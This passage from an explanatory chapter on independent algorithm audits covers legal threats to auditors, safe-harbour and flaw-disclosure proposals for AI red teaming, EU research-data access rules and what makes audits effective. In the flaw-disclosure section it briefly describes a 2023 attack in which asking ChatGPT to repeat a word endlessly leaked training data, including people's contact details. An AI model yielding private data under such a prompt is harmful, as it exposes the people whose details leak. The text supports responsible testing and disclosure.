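The journalists used the same products as the public, so no developer could give them an improved version for the test. They could also make a limited comparison with a smaller test the BBC had run on its own a few months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent. This is weaker evidence of an audit's effect than the re-test of Gender Shades, because both rounds covered the same four assistants, with no company outside the first test for comparison, and developers replace their models every few months anyway.

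The auditors also had a stake in the result. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for attention, and the BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 for using its content. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but what counts as "significant" is a matter of judgement, so readers should check the published examples before relying on the totals.

### Bans, threats and lawsuits

Most websites have terms of service that forbid false accounts, automated data collection, or both. In the United States, auditors long feared that breaking such terms was also a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who obtains information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access, and prosecutors could argue that a website's terms defined what it had authorised.

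In June 2016 Sandvig, three other researchers and a news organisation challenged this part of the law. One of the researchers was Christo Wilson, who later led the pymetrics audit. Wilson and his colleague Alan Mislove planned to post fake jobs and applicant profiles on recruitment sites and test whether race or sex affected how the sites ranked the applicants. They would have stated in every profile that it was fake. Even so, a senior Justice Department official would not rule out prosecution, and Mislove said he worried about the risk to his students.

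In March 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the Act "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites". One judge's reading did not bind other courts, so the researchers appealed. They dropped the appeal only after the Supreme Court interpreted the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. The ACLU of D.C., which represented the researchers, says in its case summary, also titled *Sandvig v. Barr*, that this confirmed their victory. It took five years to establish that they could run the study without committing a federal crime.

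The victory was also limited, because the Supreme Court did not decide whether a written policy, as opposed to a technical barrier, could ever make access unauthorised. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that false accounts on hiring or housing sites do not by themselves justify charges, but a later administration could change that policy. A company can also still sue for breach of contract.

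In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped data in reports criticising the platform. Free-speech groups argued that a company shouldn't be able to use a contract to recover losses caused by criticism, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. The judge dismissed the claims on 25 March 2024 and wrote that the case was about punishing the group for its speech. X appealed, so the group's legal costs continued.

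In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, published screenshots from X in which major companies' advertisements appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued, claiming that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, then refreshed the page until the two appeared together. X said that nobody else on the platform had seen such a pairing for three of the advertisers. If X was right about the method, the screenshots showed that its system could produce these pairings but not that ordinary users would often see them, which is the usual weakness of test accounts.

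X's companies also sued in Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that a US appeals court allowed the foreign cases to continue in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to try to stop them. Media Matters said it had by then spent millions of dollars on its defence. A company can therefore make an audit very costly for the auditor without proving that the audit was wrong.

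A company can also obstruct an audit by closing the auditor's account, which costs less than suing. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers, who had installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw. Facebook said that it was protecting privacy, as a Federal Trade Commission order required, but a Commission official replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films, and banned him again when he opened another account to continue testing.

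### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* ("red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system fail). A legal safe harbour would commit an AI company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts for the testing.

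The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher asking a model for bomb-making instructions looks much like a criminal asking for them. If the company decides which researchers are genuine, it can favour friendly ones, and the audit again depends on the company's permission. Longpre and colleagues suggest having universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or giving suspended users a proper appeal. Independent vetting would reduce favouritism, although an artist like Southen, who has no institution behind him, might still struggle to qualify.

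A protected tester also needs somewhere to send the results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), recommends three changes modelled on software security:

1. Testers would report flaws in a standard form, with enough detail for somebody else to reproduce them.
2. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, including biased or dangerous answers as well as security holes, and that protect the people who report them.
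3. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might affect.

The third change matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. A tester who tells only one developer may leave other developers' models exposed, but publishing immediately helps attackers. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

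These proposals rely mostly on developers' promises. A developer can accept a report and leave the model unchanged. Publishing the findings after a fixed delay puts some pressure on the developer, as it did in Gender Shades, unless the tester has agreed to stay silent until the developer is satisfied.

### Data access under Article 40

The European Union has gone further by giving some researchers a legal right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers the same large platforms and search engines that must pay for yearly audits under Article 37, but the researchers work for neither the platform nor its auditor. Article 40 creates two kinds of access.

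| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | Data that users can already see, such as public posts | Data that the platform doesn't publish |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at a research organisation whom a national regulator has vetted |
| Who orders access | The Act itself | The regulator, through a request to the platform |
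| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying those risks, or how well the platform reduces them |

Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. Those who receive internal data must also publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. A newspaper would not normally count as a research organisation. Article 40 also does not cover hiring tools or risk scores like COMPAS.

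Receiving data doesn't necessarily let an auditor test an algorithm. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) argues that existing outside methods have revealed important harms but are hard to transfer between platforms. It recommends giving auditors limited access to the scores a platform uses to predict how relevant a post or advertisement is to each user. Auditors could then test whether those scores differ between groups, rather than guess from what users happened to see.

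The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for breaking the rule on public data. It found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to scrape public data and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's misleading blue "verified" badges and its inadequate archive of advertisements. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for improving the archive and researchers' access. In Europe, X had broken the law by imposing on eligible researchers the same prohibition on scraping that it had tried to enforce against the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California.

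American officials attacked the fine as censorship. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed already lived in the United States and obtained a court order that temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Article 40's protection against a platform's refusal doesn't extend to actions like these by another government. In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine.

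### To whom the uninvited auditor answers

An adversarial auditor has no client to please, but it may also have nobody who can make it correct a mistake. Four groups can hold it to account to some degree.

*Peers* can do so if the auditor publishes its data and methods, as ProPublica did. Without the data, Northpointe could have disputed ProPublica's conclusion but not recalculated the results. Peer review and replication serve part of the purpose that re-checks served in Gujarat, but nobody pays for them or guarantees that they will happen.

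Funders can influence which systems an auditor examines because they can withdraw their money, even if they never ask to change a finding. Readers should check an auditor's donors as carefully as they would check a contracted auditor's clients.

Courts can punish a false and damaging accusation, which is a legitimate check. But defending a case costs so much that a wealthy company can use a weak claim to silence an accurate critic.

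The people an auditor speaks for have the least power over the auditor. The women mislabelled by the face classifiers didn't elect Buolamwini and Gebru and couldn't have dismissed them. Some auditors work more closely with those affected. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, brings cases with content moderators and gig workers, who can at least tell Foxglove when it has misunderstood their problem.

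The auditor, in turn, can't make the company answer. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) carried out a separate audit of Amazon's face recognition, and Amazon defended the technology. It stopped selling the product to American police only in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism in policing, when IBM and Microsoft made similar commitments. The audits had given campaigners and legislators evidence, but the protests probably determined the timing.

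### Which audits lead to consequences

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what makes an audit effective. They collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022. They also examined audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies, and looked for documented effects on the systems or companies audited.

| Auditors | Typical consequences | Example |
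|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Legal action, changes to products, new research | Facebook agreed with the US Justice Department to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements |
| Campaign groups | Lawsuits won, bans and suspensions of use | The ACLU obtained an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for disabled people in Idaho |
| Regulators | Fines and orders | Britain's data regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
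| Academics | Often unclear; sometimes repairs or withdrawals | The makers of a large image collection withdrew it after an audit |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or unpublished | ORCAA's work had some indirect influence on US policy |

They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. Academic auditors often treated publication as the goal and seldom demanded specific changes. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14 per cent of abstracts for academic audits of products, models and algorithms, against 33 per cent of those for wider studies of the institutions and communities around a system.

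Birhane and colleagues concluded that the auditor's profession and the timing of the audit mattered less than how the auditor framed and used the results. Effective auditors tended to name a company, describe a specific harm, say what should change and work with people who could apply pressure. *Can AI be Accountable?* concludes from this that an auditor should state the problem and the goal as well as the method. If these are missing, a company can present the existence of an audit as an answer to its critics, a practice known as "audit-washing".

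The comparison between professions is less well supported than the advice. Birhane and colleagues searched systematically for academic papers, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. Comparing famous investigations with every paper at a set of conferences will make journalists look more effective, because it leaves out the investigations that changed nothing. Academic work may also take longer to have an effect. Anyone assessing Gender Shades in the week it appeared would have found newspaper coverage and one company's new software, but not the bans on police use of face recognition that several American cities later adopted.
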